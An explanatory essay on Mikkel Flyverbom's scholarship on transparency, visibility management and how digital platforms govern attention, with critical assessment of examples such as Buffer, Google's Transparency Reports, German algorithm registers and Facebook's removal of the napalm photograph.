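# Mikkel Flyverbom on transparency, visibility and governing digital technology

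## Who Mikkel Flyverbom is, and the belief about transparency he disputes

Mikkel Flyverbom is professor of communication and digital transformations at Copenhagen Business School. He studies organizations and communication, and draws a good deal on the sociology of technology. His staff page, Copenhagen Business School's *Mikkel Flyverbom*, lists three lines of research: how data and algorithms change what people can know, how public and private bodies try to govern technology, and how transparency works in practice. An early book, *The Power of Networks* (2011), is about the global politics of the internet. He makes his argument about transparency in a later book, *The Digital Prism* (2019), which he calls the culmination of a long interest in transparency as a recipe for changing organizations and societies.

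In Denmark, he has also written a regular column on technology for the newspaper Politiken since 2018, and he chaired the government's expert group on big tech, which reported in 2023 and 2024. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Digitalisation*, he was the only researcher among the eleven members of the Danish Digitisation Council, which advises governments; the other ten were top executives from companies, trade unions and industry associations. He has sat on the Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) since 2019. His university still listed him as a member in 2026, as did HIIG, a Berlin research institute he advises, in *Mikkel Flyverbom, Prof. Dr*. The council's founding mandate, Finansministeriet's *Kommissorium for Dataetisk Råd* (2019), sets four-year terms, renewable once, so a member who joined in 2019 could stay until 2027. The council advises parliament, ministers and public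 authorities on the ethics of data and new technology, makes recommendations that also concern private companies, and tries to encourage public debate. It is independent of the government and may not take sides in individual cases or rule on whether anyone has broken the law.

### Digitalization and datafication

Digitalization means organizing social life through and around digital technologies. For example, a household that once paid for a newspaper now finds news through Facebook, and the advertisers have moved there too. Datafication means turning activities, relations and movements into digital traces that someone can store, sort and analyze. A person who walks across town with a phone leaves a GPS trail, whether or not they wanted to record the walk.

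In the introduction to the book, Flyverbom treats digitalization as the older process and datafication, a term he takes from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, as the newer one. Information used to be scarce and expensive to store. Now a few companies hold enormous amounts of it, and they or others can repeatedly use the same traces in decisions about anything from shopping to health to crime.

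Datafication matters for an argument about transparency because it creates records that nobody decided to disclose. A company publishes an annual report by choice or because a law requires it, but a phone can leave a GPS trail just because it is on. This can encourage the belief that everything will soon be visible, and that whatever is visible will also be understood. Mark Zuckerberg came close to stating this belief in 2013, at a meeting on Facebook's financial results, when he described users' posts as helping to build "the clearest model of everything there is to know in the world". Flyverbom also cites a more sweeping argument from 2008, that researchers would soon have no need of theories because the digital evidence would be enough without them.

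He sets these hopes in a longer history. Early writers on the internet expected it to give everyone a voice and to weaken the control of governments, editors and corporations. Social media revived that expectation. Then in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, leaked documents that exposed the scale of American surveillance. They showed that governments routinely collected citizens' digital traces and that internet companies supplied much of the data, largely out of public view. The traces had made citizens visible to agencies and companies, but citizens had learned almost nothing about either before the leak.

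### The transparency formula

Flyverbom calls the belief behind these hopes the transparency formula. The belief is that information is equivalent to clarity and that more information leads directly to accountability, which he calls a "simple and deceptive formula". It can be written out as an argument with three steps.

1. Disclosure produces information. An organization that opens its accounts or its email gives other people facts they did not have.
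2. Information produces insight. People who have the facts understand what the organization is doing.
3. Insight produces accountability and better conduct. People who understand can object, punish or go elsewhere, and an organization that expects this behaves better.

The image that usually goes with the formula dates from 1913, when the American lawyer Louis Brandeis, who later sat on the Supreme Court, wrote that sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants. Flyverbom complains that a movement of organizations, companies and activists now treats transparency as a disinfectant for any social problem.

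Brandeis wanted investment bankers to tell investors how much commission they took on the securities they sold. All three steps are simple here. Disclosing the commission gives investors a definite number, they can compare it with other numbers, and those who find it too high can refuse to buy, which gives the banker a reason to lower it. The formula looks reasonable in this case. Much of the trouble comes from extending it to things that are nothing like a commission, such as the inner workings of an advertising system or the daily conduct of an office.

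The formula has influence as long as companies and politicians answer complaints as if it were true, as Zuckerberg did before the US Congress, in one of Flyverbom's own examples. One could object that hardly anyone believes it in such a simple form. A campaigner for freedom of information, for instance, knows that documents need journalists to read them and courts to act on them. That objection seems fair up to a point, and Flyverbom's introduction sketches the movement more than it quotes it.

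### Google, Facebook and Buffer

The book opens with three companies that present themselves as supporters of transparency. Each gives a reason to doubt a different step of the formula, though Flyverbom does not sort them this way.

Flyverbom opens his book with Google's secrecy. The company's search engine makes the world's information available, its work culture prizes openness, and it pushes for more transparency in politics. Yet visitors to its Silicon Valley headquarters, Flyverbom writes, must first sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to pass on anything they learn inside or even to mention the agreement. He adds that nobody can find out what Google earns in particular countries, and that nobody at the company will talk about how it makes money from user data across its services. He had better access than most people who write about this. In his acknowledgments, he thanks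 Google for a research award that let him spend a semester at Stanford and gave him contacts inside the company, and he mentions conversations with policy directors and senior staff at Google and Facebook. Readers should know about the award, though it evidently did not stop him from opening the book this way.

Strictly, the Google story doesn't count against the formula, which is that if an organization shares information, clarity and accountability follow. Google refused to share, so the formula wasn't tested, and a believer can reply that Google should disclose more. But the story does illustrate that an organization that discloses information usually also decides what to disclose, so "more transparency" can mean a great deal of information about the subjects it is happy to discuss and none about the rest.

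The Facebook example concerns the step from information to insight. In 2018 members of Congress questioned Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. He told them repeatedly that users have "complete control" over their data because they can choose who sees what in their privacy settings. Those settings work as promised, but they cover only what a user shows to other people. As Flyverbom points out, third parties can track users and extract data about them, and Facebook compiles data on users, their friends and people who have never joined, then fills the gaps with data bought from brokers. The settings include none of this, and the company declines to explain how it uses the data.

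This is a better case against the formula than the non-disclosure agreement, because here disclosure did take place. Users got accurate information about one part of the system, but it told them little about the rest. Someone who studied the settings might well come away more confident but no better informed about where their data went. Flyverbom gives no evidence of what users believed, so the example shows only that this could happen. A believer in the formula can still reply that Facebook could have disclosed more. That reply is somewhat weaker here, because the believer now has to say how much disclosure would be enough for a user to understand the whole arrangement, and whether anyone would read it.

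Buffer, a small social media company, went much further than the other two. Everyone there can see all emails, and employees can take as much vacation as they like, as long as they tell everyone about it. Flyverbom reports that people used the shared email less and less and moved their conversations to other channels. He also reports that hardly anyone went on holiday, especially because employees could see that their bosses never took time off.

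Buffer disclosed the information, and its staff received and understood it, but the last step, from insight to better conduct, failed. Staff who could see their bosses' empty holiday calendars sensibly concluded that the firm expected them to stay at work, and they did. Knowledge about others changed behavior, as the formula predicts, but in a direction the policy's designers can't have wanted.

The email half of the story challenges a more basic assumption in the formula, that the information already exists and disclosure simply brings it into the open. At Buffer, people changed their behavior because they were being observed. Once the whole company could read every message, staff wrote fewer of them, and the open channel came to hold less of what colleagues were really telling each other. More disclosure in one place had produced concealment in another. This seems to me more like all-too-familiar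 office behavior than a paradox, but a believer in transparency cannot solve the problem by asking for more openness, since openness caused it.

The holiday half of the Buffer example is weaker evidence than it looks. Buffer removed the fixed holiday allowance and made everyone's choices public at the same time. People with no set number of days may take fewer even when nobody is watching, and Flyverbom offers no comparison with a firm that made only one of these changes. He also gives no figures for holidays or email. The example illustrates how openness can go wrong, but it would take a proper study to show how often it does.

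### How far the claim goes

Some of the book's admirers have read it as an attack on transparency itself. In an endorsement on Cambridge University Press's page for Flyverbom (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, writes of a "pandemic of transparency" and asks whether democracy can survive it. A reviewer for the library magazine Choice took the book's message to be that more data will lead to opacity and secrecy without proper governance.

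Flyverbom claims less than that in his introduction. He grants that digital transparency brings some clarity and insight, but adds that it also gives people reasons to hide. He isn't asking for less disclosure, since he criticizes Google and Facebook because they won't explain what they do with people's data. His argument also leaves room for disclosure to help against corruption or misconduct. A published list of payments can expose a bribe if the list is complete, somebody able to read it does so, and somebody with the power to act then acts. These are the three steps of the formula, treated as conditions to check in each case. Flyverbom doesn't claim in the introduction that the steps usually fail, and three examples can only show that they sometimes do.

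The Data Ethics Council has asked for openness that fits this more modest reading. In a response to a draft law on AI in elder care, Dataetisk Råd (2025) asked for documentation and information for citizens, and for explanations that the people affected could follow, suited to the person and the situation. It recommended that someone should be able to explain, for every AI system in health and welfare, what the technology does, why the service uses it and what consequences it may have. The chair, Johan Busse, signed the response on behalf of the whole council, so it does not prove what Flyverbom himself thinks. The council does treat turning information into insight as work that somebody has to do, and it notes that a busy working day in the sector may leave little time for explanations.

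## Transparency as the management of what others can see

Flyverbom replaces the transparency formula with an account in which people who disclose something help determine who can see what, and by what means. He calls this visibility management and treats transparency as one form of it.

### What the term covers

The fullest definition is in *The Management of Visibilities in the Digital Age* (Flyverbom, Leonardi and colleagues, 2016), which he wrote with three colleagues in California to introduce a set of journal articles. They use the term for all the ways organizations "seek to curate and control their presence, relations, and comprehension" in dealing with the world around them. They use "management" to mean steering in a broad sense, some of it implicit, rather than a manager supervising employees.

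Under this definition, visibility management includes disclosure, secrecy and surveillance, and one organization often does all three at once. Disclosure is the release of information, whether intended (an annual report) or not (a leak). Secrecy is keeping something out of view, and surveillance is watching other people. For example, a supermarket with a loyalty card advertises its prices, keeps its profit margins secret and records what each customer buys. Asking only whether the supermarket is transparent would miss that it knows far more about its customers than they know about it.

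The definition also covers cases that none of the ordinary words describe. For example, an organization can hide a document without keeping it secret, by publishing it along with a hundred thousand others so that hardly anyone will find it.

Flyverbom complains that people now call every kind of observation "surveillance", from reading social media posts to tracking citizens, so the word has too many meanings to be useful. The same could happen to "visibility management", which covers glass office buildings, leaks and spying programs. The term is useful only if it leads to narrower questions. Flyverbom (2016) raises some of these through two claims in *Transparency*, an article from the same journal issue.

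### Every disclosure passes through a device

Flyverbom argues that transparency is always mediated, meaning that people never see an organization directly, only through a report, a camera, a website, a meeting or some other device that shapes what they see. He compares this to the control panel of a nuclear plant, where the operator sees signals on the panel, not the reactor. A light might show that the system has sent a valve the signal to close, for instance, but not whether the valve closed. An operator who forgets the difference can make a terrible mistake, and Flyverbom thinks people make a milder version of it whenever they treat a disclosure as the thing it describes.

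Flyverbom describes what a device does in terms of affordances, which are what a technology makes possible or hard for the people who use it. Affordances depend on people's purposes as well as on the technology. Flyverbom and three colleagues take four from an earlier review of research on digital technology at work: visibility, persistence, editability and association. A message on a company's internal social network has all four. Colleagues outside the conversation can read it, it is still there next year, the writer can polish it before posting, and readers can work out who is close to whom. An ordinary phone call has almost none of these affordances. Flyverbom and his colleagues also argue that visibility is the root of the other three, which seems doubtful for editability, since a writer can revise a draft that nobody else will ever see.

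The format of Facebook's public question sessions strongly affected what users could learn from them. Zuckerberg gave himself an hour to answer users' questions, and close to 70,000 questions and comments came in, about 19 a second, so nearly all of them had to go unanswered. Even if he had answered every question he took with complete honesty, the selection would still have determined most of what users learned. Flyverbom makes a similar point about Google's Friday staff meetings, where employees can ask anything. He suggests that a large, sociable crowd at the end of the week may discourage some questions, though he doesn't report which ones people asked.

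He also claims that every disclosure involves selectivity, directionality and interpretation. Selectivity means that somebody decides what to disclose, to whom, and what to keep out of sight. Directionality means that disclosure lets particular people see particular others. Here Flyverbom borrows from David Heald, a scholar of public administration. In Heald's scheme, upward transparency lets superiors watch their subordinates, and downward transparency lets subordinates or citizens watch those in charge. Transparency can also let people in an organization see what happens outside it, or let outsiders see in. Interpretation means that an audience has to make sense of what it sees, so a set of accounts may be clear to an auditor but meaningless to a shareholder.

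### Google's Transparency Reports

Google publishes regular Transparency Reports on how and when governments have asked it to remove material, and on when a country has blocked the internet altogether. It also counts government requests for data about its users, and in 2013 it announced that these had doubled in three years. The reports name governments that would presumably prefer to keep their censorship secret. Flyverbom accepts that the reports contain important information.

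The selection is fairly easy to see in the reports, which cover the conduct of states and direct attention away from that of Google and the rest of the internet industry. Yet governments can only ask Google for people's data because Google has collected it. Google explained in 2013 that it also had to leave out requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers intelligence gathering, because, according to the US Department of Justice, the law did not allow it to publish anything about them. Flyverbom notes that Google began to discuss such limits only after Snowden's leak. Until then, a reader could easily have taken the reports as complete.

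Flyverbom suggests that one can see this reporting as a way to distract attention from Google. He gives no evidence that Google intended this, and a report on government requests has to be mostly about governments. But the suggestion is useful whatever Google intended, because someone who relied on the reports would learn a good deal about censorship abroad and very little about how the company uses the information it holds.

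Directionality explains part of this. Google's reports give citizens a downward view of governments, but not of Google itself. A company can gain a reputation for openness by regularly publishing figures about others, even if outsiders learn no more about the company itself.

Flyverbom doesn't study who reads the reports. The most likely readers are journalists and digital rights campaigners, and other people probably see the figures in news stories, if at all. He points out that it is unclear how Google compiles its data, which makes the figures hard for anyone to interpret. The doubling of requests might mean that governments had become more intrusive, that Google had more users, or that more police forces had learned where to ask. Readers can't conclude much from the number without this information, and a campaigner and a government lawyer will probably make different assumptions about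 what is missing.

### Police body cameras

A report is somebody's summary, so it leaves things out. Body cameras are a harder case for Flyverbom, because a recording seems to show what happened without relying on anyone's account.

He answers that a camera records only part of an encounter and that viewers supply the rest. He relies on a 2014 article by Ready and Young in the magazine Slate. They point out that two people can watch the same footage and disagree about what led up to it, because the camera wasn't running thirty seconds earlier. They also think video could make some controversies worse, since people with strong convictions may use what they see to support their beliefs about what they can't see. The article is an opinion piece and Flyverbom cites no experiment with viewers, so the polarizing effect is only a possibility.

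The case is stronger than Flyverbom makes it, because a camera worn on an officer's chest points away from the officer. People wanted a way to watch the police, but the camera mostly films the people officers meet.

But Flyverbom goes too far when he writes that cameras "do not provide objective information" because pictures need interpretation. A thermometer reading also needs interpretation, yet it is still objective information. A recording that shows a man with both hands in the air refutes a report that he was pointing a gun, whatever the viewer's sympathies. A recording can rule out some accounts of an event and leave several others possible. That is less than many supporters of body cameras hoped for, but it can still be much more than a police report alone provides.

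### Transparency that changes the organization

In the examples so far, the organization mostly stays the same while others look at it. Albu and Flyverbom drew a distinction in 2019 that also allows for the organization to change. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) summarizes it. On a verification approach, transparency lets people see what an organization is really like, judge whether it is legitimate, and act. On a performative approach, transparency helps to produce a different organization. "Performative" here means that making something visible is itself an act with consequences, not that the act is insincere.

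Buffer's unused holidays were an example of this, but a 2012 factory study by Bernstein is better evidence because it compared production lines with and without an audience. *Behavioral Visibility* (Leonardi and Treem, 2020) reports that the study took place in a technology parts plant where an open layout put everyone's work on display. Workers had found more efficient ways to do their jobs, but they hid them for fear that observers would think they were breaking the rules. An intervention then isolated some production lines from view, and workers on those lines were more likely to experiment and less likely to turn out defective products.

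The study also shows why verification and performance are hard to separate in practice. A manager who walked through the open plant would have seen people doing real work, but only as they did it when watched, and would have learned little about how they could work unobserved.

Murray-Rust and colleagues turn the performative idea into advice for designers of civic AI, meaning AI in public services, such as systems that decide on benefits or issue parking fines. They want "meaningful transparency", which should relate to the lives of the people affected, be technically feasible, and be actionable. They cite Albu and Flyverbom for the last condition and explain that transparency should be able to shape the organization it makes visible. For example, people should be able to contest a decision, or discover that they belong to a group that the system treats unfairly. They should also have some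 influence over whether the authority buys and uses such a system.

This changes Albu and Flyverbom's idea quite a lot. They describe how transparency shapes an organization, for better or worse, so a disclosure that made officials write fewer things down would count. Murray-Rust and colleagues want the change to help citizens, so their condition depends on who can act on the information. They quote the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's observation that transparency has limited consequences for people with no choice. The investors Brandeis had in mind could refuse to buy a security, but someone on benefits can't take their case to a rival welfare office, so they need a right to object that somebody will enforce. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of such a system.

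### German algorithm registers

Algorithm registers allow a more concrete test of the general claim that disclosure is selective and needs an audience. A register is a public list of the algorithms that authorities use, with some information about each. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) examined the two main German registers. They don't draw on Flyverbom, so their findings bear on the general claim but don't test his own research.

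They turned the requirements of a 2025 proposal for a national German register into checklists. They then looked at what an ordinary visitor could find on two platforms and marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, unfulfilled or impossible to check from outside. One platform, MaKI, lists AI in public administration. The other, PLS, has the wider purpose of promoting AI research and innovation. It lists 1,305 projects, many of which have nothing to do with the authorities.

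MaKI opened in January 2025 with 46 working applications. By May 2026 it had 115 active systems and 205 more at various stages of planning or retirement. Its entries cover basic facts fairly well, such as a system's purpose and the institution responsible, but they cover risk badly. MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, in which an authority sets out how a system might harm people's privacy and how it plans to address that harm. These fields were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analyzed. PLS has no such fields.

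Authorities enter their systems voluntarily, and Peljto and colleagues could not establish how many systems the authorities had left out. They found no entries from the Federal Criminal Police Office or the federal police, despite what they call credible reports of AI in law enforcement. The report they link to is about the police of one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, so it doesn't prove that the federal forces have systems to list. But there are similar gaps elsewhere. Earlier researchers found that the registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. EU law puts systems for policing, migration and asylum in a section of its planned high-risk AI database that is closed to the public.

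This is good evidence that the authorities are selective about what they disclose, and they tend to leave out the systems that citizens would have most reason to ask about. It is weaker evidence against the transparency formula, because a believer can reply that the authorities should fill in the fields and register everything. A checklist audit can't show what would happen if they did. The method also has limits, which the researchers acknowledge. It counts a missing logo as heavily as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. It is also a little unfair to judge PLS as a register, since it wasn't designed to be one.

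Dutch research that Peljto and colleagues summarize goes further by including the people who use and fill in a register. Nieuwenhuizen (2024) found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Oversight bodies and civil society groups told her that the information was of limited use to them. But she also found that registering a system made civil servants think about whether it was justified, its legal basis and how they were managing its risks. This fits the performative view, although unlike the open factory, the register seems to have changed the organization for the better.

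### Why an explanation of an algorithm may explain little

Even if an authority completed its entry and fully explained how the system works, most people would learn little from it. A driver who gets a parking fine from a system that reads number plates needs the photograph, to check whether the system mistook a B for an 8, and the name of someone who can cancel the fine. The driver does not need to know how the software recognizes characters.

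Murray-Rust and colleagues make this complaint more generally. They argue that most work on explaining AI is too technical for lay people to follow, and that it covers the model but leaves out the organization around it. An affected person often needs to know why the authority wanted the system, who owns the data and whether anybody checks the results, none of which is in the code.

Some experimental evidence supports these doubts. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite 2021 work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see the workings of a simple, clear model did not make better decisions with it. The extra information could even make them worse at noticing the model's mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in. This is a problem for the transparency formula, since the researchers had disclosed everything and chosen a model that looked easy to understand.

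Many commercial systems are also hard to explain because they keep changing. Leonardi and Treem point out that search engines regularly show different rankings to different groups of users to see which gets more clicks, and then adjust the algorithm. A description of the ranking may be out of date by the time someone reads it, or may apply only to a version shown to other users.

Technical disclosure is still useful. The driver can contest one fine but can't tell whether the system misreads some kinds of plate more often than others. Finding this out takes a large sample of decisions and someone trained to analyze it. A regulator or a university group could do this, and the public would benefit without having to read any code. Different readers need different disclosures, and expert access to company data is a political question of its own.

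### Visibility that nobody planned

An academic reviewer of *The Digital Prism* worries that Flyverbom's vocabulary makes people look more strategic than they are. Words such as "curating" and "managing" suggest thought and intention, but much of what people do online is routine, and they may not think about how it looks. The reviewer still thinks the framework applies just as well when people have no plan for who sees them or how.

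That answer works if "management" need not involve a manager. Flyverbom and his co-authors do allow for implicit management, but they also define management by what organizations "seek" to control, and in the book Flyverbom describes transparency as managing visibilities "in careful and strategic ways". He also writes in the 2016 article that companies seem to leak information strategically, giving the example of an iPhone 4 prototype that somebody left in a bar in 2010. He offers no evidence that Apple planned it, and an employee's carelessness would explain the story equally well. It is safer to ask separately what an arrangement shows and hides, and whether somebody intended it to do so. Anyone can investigate the first question by looking at the arrangement, but the second requires evidence about intentions, such as interviews or internal documents.

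Leonardi, who co-wrote the definition of visibility management, later worked with Jeffrey Treem on a concept that depends less on intention, called behavioral visibility. In their sense, behavior is visible when third parties can observe some representation of it with minimal effort and infer patterns, causes or motives from it, rightly or wrongly. People often produce such representations without choosing to, when they buy groceries, make a phone call or go for a run. The concept even covers glaciers, which have no intentions but whose movements become visible through measuring instruments.

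The contrast with visibility management holds only partly. Leonardi and Treem list three ways in which behavior becomes visible: deliberate self-presentation, the aggregation of many small traces into a pattern, and the ranking of information by algorithms. The last two can work without any decision by the person observed, but someone still has to choose which traces to combine or write the program that ranks the information. For example, a supermarket's analysts plan what to find out about shoppers, including those who have no plan for how to appear to the supermarket.

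People can also start to manage their visibility once they notice it. Leonardi and Treem studied computer technicians at a research laboratory who worked alone and wrote up each repair for their department head. Their colleagues could also read these notes and began to use them to judge who was an expert, with long and elegant notes making a good impression. When the head let technicians assign jobs to whoever seemed most expert, some began to write up work they had never done. One of them wanted to learn a particular kind of repair, and reasoned that nobody would assign it to a technician who didn't already seem to know how to do it.

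## How digital technologies govern by shaping what people see and know

Managing what people see can be a way to govern them. In *Disclosing and concealing*, Flyverbom (2016) observes that researchers on internet governance have mostly asked how to govern digital technologies. He proposes that they also ask how these technologies govern.

Early researchers in the field studied technical bodies such as ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Later researchers studied international summits and who should take part in decisions about privacy, security and rights. Both groups treated the internet mainly as something to govern. Flyverbom thinks this view leaves out too much now that people use digital technologies to work, take part in politics and keep up with their families. The design of those technologies affects what people notice and do, even where nobody has made a rule.

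### Regulation and ordering

Regulation is deliberate intervention to change behavior, usually through rules, as when a state bans an advertisement or a company bans nudity on its platform. Ordering is broader and includes anything that shapes what people notice, know and do, with or without formal rules. When Flyverbom writes that technologies govern, he means that they order in this sense, not that they have intentions.

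Facebook's news feed is an example of ordering without regulation. In *The Digital Prism*, Flyverbom notes that platforms favor what people like and share most, which makes sensational stories more visible than complicated ones. Suppose the residents of a town get their local news this way, and hear a lot about a burglary but nothing about a cut to the school budget. No rule stops anyone from posting about the budget, and nobody at Facebook wanted the town to ignore it. The residents' ignorance is a side effect of the company designing the feed to hold people's attention.

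Flyverbom calls this governing because what people can see guides their attention, which affects what they can know and therefore what they can act on. One of his examples is development agencies, which usually rely on national statistics or household surveys but can now also look for signs of a food crisis in digital traces. Suppose an agency watches for sudden increases in online messages about food prices. The messages make some hungry people visible, mostly those with phones. A sudden increase gets the staff's attention, but constant hunger in a village without phones does not. The staff learn much about emergencies and little about lasting poverty, so they are more likely to send food than to pay for irrigation.

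Flyverbom takes the idea that seeing, knowing and governing are connected from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied power in ordinary practices and forms of knowledge as well as in laws. He also draws on the sociologist Andrea Brighenti, who proposed in 2007 that social scientists treat visibility as a category of its own. Flyverbom uses Brighenti's work to ask how technologies widen or narrow what people can do by changing what they can see.

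The argument looks a little like the transparency formula, so Flyverbom has to avoid assuming that each step leads to the next. He mostly avoids this by writing that technologies "afford and condition" ordering, meaning that they make some outcomes easier without guaranteeing them. Someone therefore has to show, case by case, that a change in what people saw changed what they did. The article doesn't attempt this, and Flyverbom offers its illustrations as suggestions for research.

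Flyverbom writes that internet companies use transparency reports to promote policy based on numbers rather than on what they regard as policymakers' emotional reactions.

Another example is how platforms come to look like utilities. People mostly know Google or Facebook through a search box or a feed, and seldom think about the staff behind them. Flyverbom argues that the companies encourage this impression because it helps them avoid the strict rules that apply to news companies. In 2016 the public learned that people as well as algorithms had chosen stories for Facebook's Trending list, which made the company look more like a newspaper.

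### The napalm photograph

Later that year, Facebook removed one of the best-known photographs of the Vietnam War, which shows a naked girl, Kim Phuc, running from a napalm attack. Flyverbom credits it to Nick Ut of the Associated Press, as was usual when he wrote. Nobody disputes that the photograph is genuine, but World Press Photo's *Authorship attribution suspended for ‘The Terror of War’* explains that two other photographers may have been better placed to take it. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Associated Press also found open questions but still credits Ut.

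The Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted the picture in August 2016, according to KQED's *After Facebook Censored Iconic Photo, Norwegian Newspaper Pushed Back*. Facebook took it down and barred him from posting for 24 hours. It then removed copies posted in protest by other Norwegians, including the newspaper Aftenposten and the prime minister, Erna Solberg.

Flyverbom writes that Facebook's system automatically identified the picture as nudity, but *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies*, a Reuters report by Toh (2016), attributes the first removal to a human monitor. Facebook received more than a million complaints a day. Software passed them to monitors, who checked them against a thick internal rulebook and used as little discretion as possible. Two former employees told Reuters that trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove.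 The trainers reasoned that it showed a naked child, in distress, without her consent, and that its historical importance made no difference.

If the former employees are right, people at Facebook had already considered the picture and decided against allowing it. This matters for responsibility because "automatic deletion" makes the removal sound like an accident, when by their account the trainers had foreseen this exact case.

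Facebook defended the rule by saying that it was difficult to allow a photograph of a naked child in one instance and not in others. That is a fair point, because a large staff has to apply the rule consistently. But senior executives, including the global policy chief, Monika Bickert, soon overruled it, and Facebook restored the picture.

Even during the ban, Norwegians could see the photograph on Aftenposten's front page, and the dispute drew far more attention to it than Egeland's post would have. Hiding something doesn't always turn attention away from it, and here it failed because a newspaper and a prime minister could protest outside Facebook. Most users have no comparable outlet, and at the time Facebook allowed appeals about whole profiles and pages but not about single posts. The decision was less visible to the public than the photograph, because Facebook had long resisted calls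 to publish its detailed policies and Bickert would not explain how the executives had reached their conclusion.

The case changed the rules. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, the company introduced an exception for newsworthy material in October 2016, after the criticism. It documented 44 such decisions in the year to June 2025, 20 of them for politicians. Six of the 44 could cover more than one post. Meta doesn't say how many posts it considered under the exception but still removed, so the count can't show how generous the exception is.

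The removal was regulation by Flyverbom's definitions, because a company deliberately applied a rule. It also had an ordering effect, because it limited what people could see of a war. But the news feed is a much better example of governing without rules.

### Sorting traces before anyone acts on them

Facebook's monitors had a category for a naked child but apparently had no workable one for a historic photograph until the controversy. Flyverbom and Murray study this kind of sorting in *Datastructuring* (2018). Datastructuring means selecting and arranging digital traces before anyone acts on them. Much of it is what they call "backstage datawork", which makes information "algorithmically recognizable" so that software can assign it to a category.

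For example, a city that wants software to predict burglaries has to decide whether an attempted break-in counts, how many years of police records to use, and what to do about burglaries that nobody reported. An officer who later looks at a map of high-risk streets sees none of these decisions. Flyverbom and Murray argue that such knowledge becomes embedded in the technology, so an analyst's choice can keep affecting the map after people have forgotten it. The concept also makes ordering easier to investigate, because a researcher can find out who chose the categories and what they left out, even though how a technology guides attention is hard to observe.

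The burglary map is an attempt to act on events before they happen, another of Flyverbom's interests. Stockholm University describes his project on "anticipatory governance" as research into how big data affects the knowledge that organizations use to look ahead and influence global governance. "Seeing the World," a chapter of *The Digital Prism* (Flyverbom, 2019), also treats attempts to govern the future as a form of social ordering.

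In the 2016 article, he worries about "data doubles", a term that the sociologist Evelyn Ruppert and others use for the sum of the digital traces a person leaves. Officials may treat the double as a complete picture of the person. In predictive policing, they could then decide to watch people they have never met. Police records also depend on earlier policing. If a force sends more patrols to a street because it has made many arrests there, the patrols will probably make more arrests, and the next prediction will look well founded.

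Flyverbom takes another example from the writer Evgeny Morozov. People used to connect terrorism with history and foreign policy, but an agency that works with digital traces is likely to see it as an "information problem", to be solved by collecting enough signals to stop terrorists before they attack. Flyverbom is concerned that this turns a political question into a technical one. The contrast is overstated, since intelligence agencies intercepted messages long before big data, and a government can collect signals and still argue about its foreign policy. But the data do make a technical response much easier than a political one, and because they may prevent attacks, it is harder to argue that the agency is focusing on the wrong thing.

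### Digital architectures, Zuboff and Power

In *Overlit* (2022), Flyverbom uses the term "digital architectures" for the arrangements of technology, data and algorithms that make people visible in new ways in and around organizations. The comparison with buildings is useful because a building's layout can change how people act without any order from a manager. In Bernstein's open factory, the layout led workers to hide their better methods. A delivery company's app could have a similar effect if it tracked couriers and showed their manager a ranking. The couriers might hurry the deliveries that counted towards the ranking and neglect work that didn't count, such as helping a new colleague.

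Flyverbom claims that these architectures make managing visibilities a central concern for individuals, organizations and societies. He reflects on possible responses, but the essay is mainly a research agenda for people who study organizations.

It appeared in an exchange with essays by Zuboff and Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. Zuboff writes about surveillance capitalism, an economic order in which companies take human experience as free raw material and turn it into profit. In *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, Zuboff (2022) argues that a society can't have both surveillance capitalism and democracy, and calls for new public institutions, charters of rights and laws.

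Power is known for the idea of the "audit society", which he developed to explain accounting before the spread of digital platforms. *Theorizing the economy of traces* (Power, 2022) revises that theory in response to the other two. It proposes a "traceology", a study of how people and organizations constantly produce traces, and how these traces make up organizations, people and forms of knowledge.

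Car insurance shows how the three approaches differ. Some insurers can now track driving in real time and raise the premiums of people who take risks. Zuboff would ask who profits from the data and whether the law should allow the trade at all. Power would probably ask how a record of journeys makes it possible for an insurer to check a driver, much as accounts allow an auditor to check a company. Flyverbom's approach focuses on what the insurer can and can't see. For example, a tracking device may record that a driver braked hard but not that a child had run into the road.

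Flyverbom admires Zuboff's work, but in *Digital powers*, a review of her 2019 book, he objects that she casts technology companies as villains who deceive people and neglects how eagerly people use their services. Many people say they worry about privacy but do little to protect it. His objection is reasonable as a criticism of a theory of how the companies grew so large. It is weaker as a defense of what they do with data, because someone can like a service without agreeing to every use of their data. Zuboff's account is also clearer than a theory of ordering about who should answer for the harm.

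### What the word "governing" leaves out

If everything that influences attention governs, then shop windows, loud neighbors and the weather govern too, and we learn very little about Facebook by saying that it governs.

Hofmann, Katzenbach and Gollatz (2017), in *Between coordination and regulation*, find a related problem across the field, where some researchers use "governance" for deliberate steering and others for ordering that nobody in particular directs. Flyverbom cites an earlier version of their article to support his approach, but they define governance more narrowly than he does. They reserve the term for critical moments, when a routine stops working and people have to reconsider how they coordinate. On this definition, the argument over the napalm photograph would count as governance, but the daily removal of nude pictures from Facebook would not.

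This gives the word a clear limit, but it may leave out cases where nobody notices a problem. Routines become critical when somebody notices a problem and can make others listen, as Aftenposten did. The residents who never heard about the school budget don't know that they missed anything, so the routines of their news feed may never become critical. Flyverbom's broader word does at least include such cases.

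It would be better to keep "ordering" as the broad term and say that an arrangement governs only if somebody could change it and the people it affects can't easily avoid it. The weather doesn't govern because nobody can change it, and a shop window doesn't because people can walk past. A dominant platform's news feed governs in a town where most people get their news from it, but not where they also read a good local paper. Some cases will be borderline, but people can settle them by looking at the facts.

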